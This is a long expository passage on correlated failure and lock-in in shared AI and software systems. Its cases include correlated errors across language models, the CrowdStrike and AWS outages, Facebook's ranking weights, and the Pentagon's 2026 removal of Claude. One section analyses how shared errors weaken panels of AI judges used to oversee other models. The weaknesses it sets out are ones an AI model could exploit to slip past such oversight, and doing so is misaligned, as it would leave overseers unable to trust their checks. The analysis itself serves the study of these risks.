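An employer could try to avoid monoculture by choosing a different developer's model, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 349 language models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. On another set of questions, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when their developers and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on over 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Buying both as a precaution might therefore have given a customer little added protection.

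Comparing models' shared errors with random choice overstates their similarity, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) adjusted for this by using other models' answers to estimate how attractive each wrong option was. Across 38 models and ten sets of test questions, pairs of models still shared wrong answers more often than expected. Tieman and Markou also ran the models' ordinary writing through a compression program, which detects repeated patterns in text. The pairs with the least similar patterns had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. This measure might help buyers choose models that fail separately, but Tieman and Markou have not tested whether choosing models this way makes a combined system more reliable.

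Shared errors weaken a common form of oversight, in which several models judge another model's work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The variance formula leads to a measure of how many independent judges such a panel is worth:

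effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

For these three judges, the effective number is 1.4. Adding more judges of this kind could never raise it above 1/r, or about 1.8. The effective number measures statistical information and does not predict accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker open ones, the effective number rose to 3.8, but the majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three models alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

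In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) similarly reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites earlier work that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

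The evidence is less consistent on whether picking models from different families helps. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested 17 models that interpret images, the correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference when 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. A buyer therefore has to test the models on the same cases and compare their mistakes rather than rely on the developer's name.

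### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

The best-documented recent failure of a shared component involved Falcon, a program from the American security company CrowdStrike that monitors customers' computers for attacks. Falcon contains AI models, but the failure came from a faulty file in a separate set of detection rules, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The case matters for AI because developers of AI systems also send updates to many customers at once.

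In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to Falcon. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. At first the mismatch did no harm, because every rule accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never looked it up. On 19 July, the company sent out a rule that required a particular value for that input. Falcon tried to read the missing input, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

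The software that checked new rules missed the problem because it also assumed 21 inputs. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases missed it because they all accepted any value for the last input.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its preliminary review. It did not release the file in stages. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. If the crashes were spread evenly over the 78 minutes, at about 109,000 machines a minute, withdrawing the file after ten minutes would have limited them to about 1.1 million.

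Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. Falcon loads early when a computer starts, so many machines crashed on every restart before CrowdStrike's usual update process could deliver the corrected version. GeekWire reported that the remedy was to start each machine in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and delete the file. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, someone had to do this by hand on every computer unless the organisation's administrators could automate it. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million computers by hand would take more than two million working hours.

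CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. Stopping the release had taken 78 minutes, but removing the file from the affected machines took up to ten days. Some of the harm could not be undone. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights, and passengers who got refunds had still missed their trips.

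### A cloud outage that automation made worse

A cloud provider runs its software on its own machines, so it can usually correct a fault without visiting its customers. But its services depend on one another, and automation can spread a fault from one to another. DynamoDB, a database service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), failed in the company's Northern Virginia region late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) traces the failure to the programs that keep DynamoDB's network addresses up to date.

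AWS runs several copies of the updating program so that the others can continue if one fails. That night, one copy was running unusually slowly. Just after another copy installed a new list of addresses, the slow copy replaced it with an old one. The other copy, which was clearing away outdated lists, then deleted the old list even though it was now in use. Other computers could no longer find DynamoDB, and the automation could not repair the inconsistency. Engineers restored the addresses by hand, and the database was working again after just under three hours.

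By then the fault had spread to the system that starts new rented servers. That system uses DynamoDB to keep track of AWS's physical machines, and many of its records had lapsed. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew so many records at once that the work timed out and had to start again. Later, automatic health checks failed on working equipment that had not yet received its network settings. Engineers had to turn off part of the automation to stop it from taking that equipment out of service. New servers did not work normally until 1:50 pm, about 11 hours after DynamoDB recovered.

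Servers already running kept working, so customers who did not need new servers or the failed services could carry on. Who was affected therefore depended more on integration than on reach. AWS switched off the address automation worldwide until it could correct the flaw.

### Cascades between dependent networks

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; revised version published in *Nature*, 2010) presents a simplified model of failures that pass back and forth between two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs the same station for its electricity. A station or computer works only while its partner works and it remains connected to the main part of its own network.

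In a simple example, six stations are connected in a row, in order from 1 to 6. Each station powers the computer with the same number, and that computer controls the station. But the computers are connected in the order 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, 6.

1. Station 2 breaks down, which cuts station 1 off from the other four, so it stops too.
2. Computers 1 and 2 lose their electricity.
3. Without computer 1, computer 3 has no connection to computers 4, 5 and 6, and it stops.
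4. Station 3 loses its control computer and shuts down.

One broken station has disabled half of both networks. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a later overview, describes a similar case where one failed station blacks out more than half of the system.

Buldyrev and colleagues calculated how much damage large random networks can survive. If each point has four connections on average, a single network keeps a connected core until random failures have removed 75% of its points. Two networks that depend on each other collapse once about 39% have gone. This collapse is sudden, with about 31% of the points still working just before the threshold and almost none just beyond it. Highly connected points make a single network more robust to random failures, but they lose this advantage when they depend on poorly connected points in another network.

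Real power grids do not follow these rules. When a line fails, its current shifts to other lines and may overload one far away. A region that is cut off can sometimes keep running by itself, and control centres have backup batteries and generators. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) compared the simple model with more detailed models of power and communications. In all but the most extreme case, closer links between the power and communication networks made the grid less vulnerable, because better communication helps to control a spreading failure.

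This is a good reason not to apply the 39% threshold to any real grid. Dependence on computers can still make a blackout worse, as it did in north-eastern America in August 2003. Operators at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy were slow to notice that lines were overloading and disconnecting one after another, partly because their alarm software had failed without their knowledge.

### AI in the control of infrastructure

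Sharing an AI model could expose infrastructure operators to the same failure even if they have no physical link. *SoK* warns that a compromised model, data source or update could affect otherwise independent organisations at the same time. Its electricity-grid case is a scenario, however, and gives little evidence of how far operators already let AI control equipment.

Most documented uses are in prediction and monitoring. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports from a workshop that infrastructure operators have used AI for many years to detect unusual activity and defend against cyberattacks. It lists customer chatbots, faster code production and agents that act on instructions as potential uses of newer generative systems. As in the control-room example, a forecast can still influence control if operators rely on it.

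In a few documented cases, AI has also controlled equipment directly. In 2018, Google and its AI company DeepMind reported that an AI system was adjusting the cooling of several Google data centres. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors and chose new settings, and local control software checked these against safety limits before applying them. Operators could end AI control at any time. The Japanese company Yokogawa reported in 2022 that its AI had controlled part of a chemical plant for 35 days, and in 2023 that the plant's owner had adopted it for regular use.

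These are narrow systems with one defined task, and the accounts of them come from their developers. The accounts show that AI can hold a control role in industry, but not how common such roles are. There seems to be no public register showing how many power, water or transport operators depend on the same model. Without one, nobody can estimate r for a sector before a shared model fails.

### The case for a shared supplier

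The variance formula holds the failure rate p fixed, but a large supplier may fail much less often than many small ones. It can employ specialists a single hospital could not afford, and correct a fault for every customer in one step. In March 2021, Microsoft released fixes for flaws in its Exchange email software that attackers were already exploiting. Ten days later, by Microsoft's count, about 82,000 of the nearly 400,000 servers that organisations ran themselves were still vulnerable. The flaws did not affect Exchange Online, the version that Microsoft hosts. But central hosting has its own weak points. In 2023, attackers used one stolen Microsoft signing key to get into email accounts at more than 20 organisations.

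How much more reliable a shared supplier has to be depends on how harm grows when failures coincide. Suppose 1,000 hospitals have separate systems, each of which fails independently on one day in 1,000. If 1,000 breakdowns in one day are 1,000 times as bad as one, a shared component only needs to fail less often than each separate system did. If harm instead grows with the square of the number of hospitals down, because neighbours can no longer help, the separate systems cause about 2 units of harm a day on average, while a shared component that fails with daily probability q causes 1,000,000 × q. To cause less harm, the shared component would have to fail less than once in 500,000 days, making it more than 500 times as reliable as each separate system. The square is an assumption, but real emergencies probably lie between these two cases.

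A supplier can also reduce the correlation while keeping its customers on the same product. If it updated 100 hospitals a day and paused at the first sign of trouble, a bad update that failed immediately would disable 100 hospitals instead of 1,000. CrowdStrike now releases its detection rules in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them. Staging works less well for a fault that every customer already has, such as a program that cannot handle a particular date. All 1,000 hospitals would fail on that date, however gradually the supplier had installed the software.

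## Content ranking: systems that change the people and organisations they serve

A social media feed's ranker is the software that decides which posts each person sees first. It influences whom users follow and what publishers produce, and some of those changes may last after the operator has corrected the software. The operator therefore can't assume that people still want the same things from the software as before, as a supplier withdrawing a bad update can. Feeds are also useful for studying the control of a system that works as designed, because journalists have obtained internal documents about them and researchers have run large experiments.

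### How a feed ranker scores posts

When someone opens a feed, the platform first collects candidate posts from friends, groups, followed accounts and sometimes strangers. Machine-learning models then predict how likely this user is to respond to each post in various ways. The ranker multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P("love") + w₃ × P("angry") + w₄ × P(comment) + …

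The probabilities come from data on past behaviour, but employees choose the weights. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a *Washington Post* report based on internal documents, describes how Facebook rescores every post in a user's feed at each refresh, using predictions that can draw on more than 10,000 signals.

Suppose the ranker has to choose between a cousin's wedding photo and an angry political post for the top of a user's feed. A like is worth one point, a "love" reaction five and a comment 30. The table shows the predicted responses per 100 showings of each post to similar users, and each post's total score under two weights for the "angry" reaction.

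| Post | Likes | "Love" | "Angry" | Comments | Score if "angry" is worth 5 | Score if "angry" is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photo | 30 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Political post | 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 85 | 35 |

The political post comes first whenever the "angry" weight is above 4.5. A small lead in the score can greatly affect what spreads, because more people see the top post, and each person who shares it makes it a candidate for their friends' feeds.

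### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced a major change to how it ranked posts. Mosseri (2018), then head of its News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show them higher. It would also favour friends and family over public content. He warned that Pages, the accounts of publishers and businesses, might reach fewer people, especially if their posts drew few comments. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable.

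Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe another of the company's motives in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* report that also draws on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The new internal measure, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or reshare. Multipliers adjusted these points for how closely the people were connected.

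In tests that August, people spent less time on the platform, as Facebook had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in surveys the same summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

Publishers and political parties noticed that the new ranking rewarded divisive and negative posts. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in an email that autumn. A BuzzFeed post about things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care got little attention. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One Polish party told Facebook's researchers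 that the change had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

These accounts are good evidence that some organisations deliberately changed what they posted, but weaker evidence about politics as a whole, because they come from people with reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic, for example, had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but that period began after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before Facebook changed its ranking.

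### Three years to change a number

Facebook's staff suspected early on that a high weight for emoji reactions would favour controversial posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many "angry" reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. The main changes that Hagey and Horwitz and Merrill and Oremus report are these:

| Date | What Facebook did |
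|---|---|
| 2017 | Made each of the five new emoji reactions worth five likes |
| 2018 | Cut all five to four likes |
| Spring 2020 | Reduced a boost for civic and health posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares |
| Later in 2020 | Cut all five reactions to one and a half likes |
| September 2020 | Cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes |
| January 2021 | Capped the weight for live video at 60, down from as much as 600 |
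| August 2021 | Announced wider tests of giving predicted comments and shares less weight for political posts |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argued that the *Post* overemphasised anger, since the higher weight applied to all the new reactions. The totals partly support this objection. In 2020, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points per reaction, "angry" would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three buttons. But angry clicks were much more frequent on problematic posts, so their weight could still determine how high those posts appeared.

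Changing the weight was technically simple, because Facebook runs the ranker on its own servers. In terms of the wholesaler's loss formula, the company had noticed the problem and could have acted quickly, but it took more than a year to decide after confirming the problem itself. In late 2019, it dropped a proposal for different reaction values at the last minute. An employee later wrote that the company had chosen caution because it preferred not to distinguish between emotions.

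Employees met similar resistance when they tried to limit reshares. In April 2019, a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. A year later, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the reduced boost for reshare chains from civic and health content to other content. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This condition was difficult for any fix to meet, because MSI was the measure that had encouraged divisive posts.

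Some fixes barely affect how much people use a platform. When Facebook set the "angry" weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, while their activity did not change. Limiting reshares would probably have reduced use somewhat. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes a later experiment that removed all reshared posts from some volunteers' feeds. The control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average US user, and the group without reshares spent 64% more, so removing reshares cut time spent by about 5%. Staff had proposed much milder changes.

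Facebook describes these as ordinary problems of optimisation. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told both newspapers that people will find ways to exploit any such system, and that a dedicated team works to limit the damage. He said the company made the August 2021 change because the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed their benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. A spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, noting that some had grown for decades before Facebook existed. That may be true, but it does not explain why the company kept the "angry" weight for so long after its own researchers had linked it to misinformation.

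Facebook could change its feed quickly in an emergency. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) counts 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed around the 2020 US election, made to limit false claims of voter fraud. It also notes that, according to some employees, Facebook later withdrew the measures in the interest of growth.

### Predictions that change what they predict

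A change to a ranking weight is harder to evaluate when users and publishers respond to the ranking. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank expects an applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A ranker's predictions are also performative when publishers adapt their posts to it. The platform later trains its models on behaviour its earlier models helped produce.

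Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the loop with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same mathematics can describe a user who chooses between a political post and a sports post:

predicted chance of choosing politics = 0.5 + θ

actual chance of choosing politics = 0.5 + μ + ε × θ

Here μ is the user's own leaning towards politics, θ is the leaning the model predicts, and ε is how strongly the model influences the user. Each time the platform retrains the model on fresh data, the new θ equals μ + ε × (old θ).

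Suppose μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.3. A model trained before the feed existed predicts that the user will choose politics 60% of the time. Once the model is in use, the actual figure is 63%. The retrained model predicts 63%, which raises the actual figure to 63.9%. With further retraining, the process settles where θ = μ / (1 − ε), at 64.3%. Perdomo and colleagues call this point *performatively stable*, because retraining again returns the same model. The predictions are now correct, so an accuracy check would not reveal that the ranker has changed the user's behaviour.

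A developer who allowed for the model's influence and minimised its squared error would choose θ = μ / (1 − 2ε) instead, or 0.25 here. That model would predict that the user chooses politics 75% of the time, while the actual figure would be 67.5%. Its forecast is further off than the stable model's, but its total error is lower because the user's choices have become less random. A developer who aims only for accuracy can therefore end up making people more predictable.

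Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if a small change in the model causes only a sufficiently small change in the data, and if the error measure has a suitably regular shape. Without these conditions, it may never settle. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) extends the theory to models that strongly influence their data, assuming that the model does not affect at least a small part of what it predicts, such as an item's intrinsic quality. Neither result guarantees that the stable point is desirable, since a feed could settle at a high level of hostility.

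The framework of Perdomo and colleagues also assumes that a given model produces the same data no matter when someone deploys it. In the example, setting θ to zero would remove the ranker's influence and immediately return the user to 60%. Performative prediction alone therefore does not make a system's effects irreversible. The effects last only if the user retains something from the earlier period, such as a habit, a belief or a list of followed accounts.

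### Hidden technical debt

Other software inside the company can also depend on a ranker in ways the ranker's engineers do not know about. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). *Technical debt* is the future work that developers create when they choose a quick solution now. The paper argues that machine learning adds forms of this debt that are hard to see in the code, and summarises one as "changing anything changes everything". A model combines all its inputs, so if engineers change one, retraining can alter how much the model relies on each of the others.

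A second form involves *undeclared consumers*, which are other systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. For example, another team might use the feed's scores to decide which posts trigger a phone notification. If the feed team later doubles a weight, users could receive far more notifications, and neither team would have tested for this. Sculley and colleagues wrote from engineering experience and did not measure how common such cases are.

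Facebook's attempts to demote harmful posts show how one setting can disable another. Its software could halve the score of a post it classified as harmful, which worked for an average post with a score of a few hundred. But in 2019, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as high as a billion. Halving a billion leaves 500 million, still enough to put a post at the top of a feed. The demotion control ran as written, but boosts to posts' scores had made it useless for the most heavily promoted ones.

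Publishers depend on the ranker in a similar way, but they are outside the company, and Facebook cannot test a change on their businesses beforehand. The news site Topix got most of its traffic from Facebook and lost 53% of its total traffic in the first half of 2018. More than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that the MSI change was the final straw after years of shifting policies. If a publisher has since hired people to write posts that provoke comments, undoing the change would create switching costs for it too.

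### Switching the ranker off

The simplest way to stop a ranker's influence is to show posts in chronological order, newest first. Academics and researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, tried this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election for *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). They randomly assigned adult volunteers in the United States to a chronological feed or their usual one from 24 September to 23 December. There were around 40,000 volunteers, according to the press report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023).

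The volunteers with chronological feeds used the platforms substantially less. On Facebook, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, disagreement over issues or *affective polarisation*, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other one.

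The experiment was large enough to detect an average change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations. Over the 40 years to 2020, affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations, or roughly 0.03 a year. The result is therefore good evidence that switching off one person's ranker does not have a large, rapid effect, but a ranker that added a little polarisation each year could still have had a large effect over a decade.

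Another limit, which Iyer mentions, is that the experiment measured what happens when individual users leave the ranker, which may differ a great deal from what would happen if Facebook switched it off for everyone. The volunteers' friends still used the normal feed, so the ranker still influenced which posts those friends saw and shared. Publishers and parties also had no reason to change what they produced for a few thousand people with unusual feeds.

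Meta's involvement led some people to question the study's independence. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, the collaboration's outside observer, considered the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

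Bagchi and colleagues point out that Facebook introduced its 2020 emergency measures during the experiment, which changed the normal feed used as the comparison. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the normal feed than in the chronological one. Using separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% after the election. If the emergency measures caused the whole fall and had applied throughout the study, then without them the share of untrustworthy content would have been only about 22% lower in the normal feed than in the chronological one.

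The size of the adjustment needed is uncertain. The fall began on 3 November, so it affected only a little over half of the study. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently, and a surge in false election claims may have hidden part of the measures' effect. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that *Science*, which published the study, thought no correction was warranted, and that Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions. The criticism mainly affects the comparison of what people saw. It doesn't show that the chronological feed changed anyone's political attitudes, but it makes the null result harder to apply to Facebook's ranking in ordinary times.

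### Switching it on

An experiment that only switches a ranker off cannot show whether the ranker never changed people's attitudes or had an effect that lasted. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching the algorithm both on and off on X, formerly Twitter. X let users choose between chronological and algorithmic feeds, so the researchers did not need the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they paid active US users to keep to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 76% had used the algorithmic feed beforehand.

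Among the 1,206 users who started with the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm moved towards more conservative positions on policy and current events. The combined measure rose by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of those assigned to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. As in the Meta study, affective polarisation did not change, and neither did party identification.

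Switching the algorithm off for the other 3,759 users had no comparable effect. The same combined measure moved 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction, a statistically insignificant change. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to +0.06. This excludes a shift of 0.12 in the liberal direction, so a small sample alone does not explain the lack of a reversal.

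Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people follow help explain the difference. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations than the chronological feed did. Of the users newly exposed to the algorithm whose follow lists the researchers could see, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts in the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. Because of these choices, their chronological feeds also contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts. But users who switched the algorithm off mostly kept following the same accounts.

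This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The difference in followed accounts comes from only 556 users, and even fewer supplied data on the content of their feeds. The users who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed in ways that made them easier to influence. Reweighting the groups for age, education and other measured characteristics did not remove the difference, but traits such as a desire for control could still matter. Most importantly, the researchers did not switch the algorithm on and later off again for the same users, which would have tested much more directly whether the effect can be reversed.

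Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some further support. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. Unlike switching to a chronological feed, deactivating an account removes posts from everyone the user follows. But it also removes much that isn't due to the ranker's lasting influence, such as friends' posts and news that the user would have chosen anyway.

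If follow lists do preserve the ranker's effect, a platform could turn off the ranker in minutes and still leave much of its influence in place. To undo that influence, the platform would have to either ask users to review their lists or remove accounts from those lists for them. Users chose those accounts themselves, and the platform could not determine from any record which ones they would have chosen without the ranker.

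## Removing an AI system that an organisation depends on

When a platform turns off its ranker, it still has a working feed, because the software can sort posts by date. An organisation that has built its daily work around an AI model may have no such simple fallback, so to remove the model it has to find another way to do the work or stop doing it. In 2026, two US government orders took models made by the American company Anthropic out of use. The Defense Department needed about seven months to remove Claude, Anthropic's language model, from its systems. Anthropic withdrew two newer Claude models from every customer in about a day.

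### How lock-in arises

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the standard account of lock-in in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, firms choose between two technologies, A and B, one firm at a time and in random order. Half of the firms naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies have *increasing returns*, which means that each adoption makes a technology more valuable to later adopters. Its makers can afford to improve it, more workers learn to use it, and other companies sell products that work with it. For each firm,

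value of A = the firm's own liking for A + r × number of earlier adopters of A

and the same holds for B. Suppose each firm likes its favourite by 10 points more than the other, and r is 2. Once B is six adopters ahead, its lead is worth 12 points, so even firms that prefer A choose B. After that, every firm chooses B and the lead only grows. Until one side gets that far ahead, the lead wanders like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. It is certain to reach six eventually, and on average this takes 36 firms. Which technology wins depends on who happened to choose early. The winner may even be worse for everyone in the long run, if the other technology needed more early users before it got good.

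Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, objected that there are few proven cases of a market stuck with an inferior technology. In the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, they found only weak evidence that a rival layout was faster. They also argued that staying with an old technology is no mistake if switching would cost more than it gains. That is a fair point about efficiency, but it is less reassuring about control, because a firm can be right to keep a system for years and still be in trouble when a safety problem or a court order forces it to stop using it.

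Arthur wrote about firms in a market, but something similar can happen among teams in one organisation. Once one team has written instructions for a model, got it approved and learned its weaknesses, the next team finds it easier to use the same model than to start with another.

### When a replacement pays

An organisation that is free to choose should replace a system only if

g × T > C

Here g is the gain from the replacement per month, T is the number of months the organisation expects to use it, and C is the switching cost. For a language model, C has several parts:

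- rebuilding prompts (the written instructions a model receives) and workflows (series of automated tasks), since instructions tuned to one model may work badly with another
- testing the rebuilt workflows on realistic cases
- certification, where a regulator or security office has to approve the new system
- retraining staff, who must learn what the new model tends to get wrong
- output lost while people work more slowly or by hand, which will be larger if they have lost practice

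Suppose an organisation runs 40 workflows on one model and has five teams to move them to a replacement. If each workflow takes one team three weeks to rebuild and test, the work takes 40 × 3 / 5 = 24 weeks, before any certification. At €10,000 per team per week, the 120 team-weeks cost €1.2 million. Certification, training and lost output add another €600,000, bringing the total to €1.8 million. A replacement that saves €100,000 a month would have to stay in use for more than 18 months to pay off.

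Developers of language models often release a successor sooner than that. An organisation that expects to switch again in a year may therefore keep its old model, even though the new one would be better all year. Some of the work carries over, such as a good set of test cases or software that lets staff connect a different model without rewriting everything else, so the second switch should be cheaper than the first.

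More teams would shorten the 24 weeks but not necessarily the whole transition. If a single security office certifies one workflow a week, starting when the first are ready after three weeks, it will finish 40 weeks later, even with twice as many teams. Reach has little effect here, because doubling the number of people who use the same 40 workflows would mean more retraining but no more rebuilding.

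When a government orders an organisation to remove an AI system, the organisation must do so whether or not it considers the switch worthwhile. Switching still takes the same money and effort, and the staff who have to do the work may not share the government's reasons.

### The order to remove Claude from the Defense Department

The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, according to KIOS's *OpenAI announces Pentagon deal after Trump bans Anthropic* (2026), President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, and in the same message announced a six-month phase-out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that the company would keep serving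 the department for "no more than six months".

An immediate stop would have come one day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the military used Claude in that war.

The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, set out the details in a memo of 6 March. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that commanders had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors had the same time to stop using the products in their work for the department. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical activities that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. Anyone requesting an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

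Claude had narrow powers in these systems. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that the department used it more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, and that it had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. A source told CBS News that its main use was sifting through large numbers of intelligence reports. Like the forecasting model in the control room, it had few permissions but was hard to remove because other software and many people's routines depended on its output.

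Much of this dependence ran through Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters, in a story carried by Military Times, that it contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to connect another model and rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere in the department stood to lose agents they had built to search large collections of data. The department also told contractors to report how far they relied on Anthropic, which suggests it did not have a complete record of this reliance itself.

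### Minimal disruption or 18 months

People close to the transition disagreed widely about how hard it would be. MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit* reports that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, predicted in March that the disruption would be "minimal". The department had deployed OpenAI's models within the previous few weeks and was about to add others. Michael said workflows looked very similar from one model to the next. He also conceded in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* that Claude was particularly good at coding.

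Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. He also expected a loss of productivity.

The two men were partly talking about different things. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model is simple, and the magazine says a swap takes minutes. The work around the model is slow because each connection has to be removed separately, and whatever replaces it must pass security reviews in a department where, according to Kahn, even installing Microsoft Office takes months. She also worried that in the first weeks with a new model, people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes and overlook those of its successor.

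*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying in September that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved, that everything in Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, far faster.

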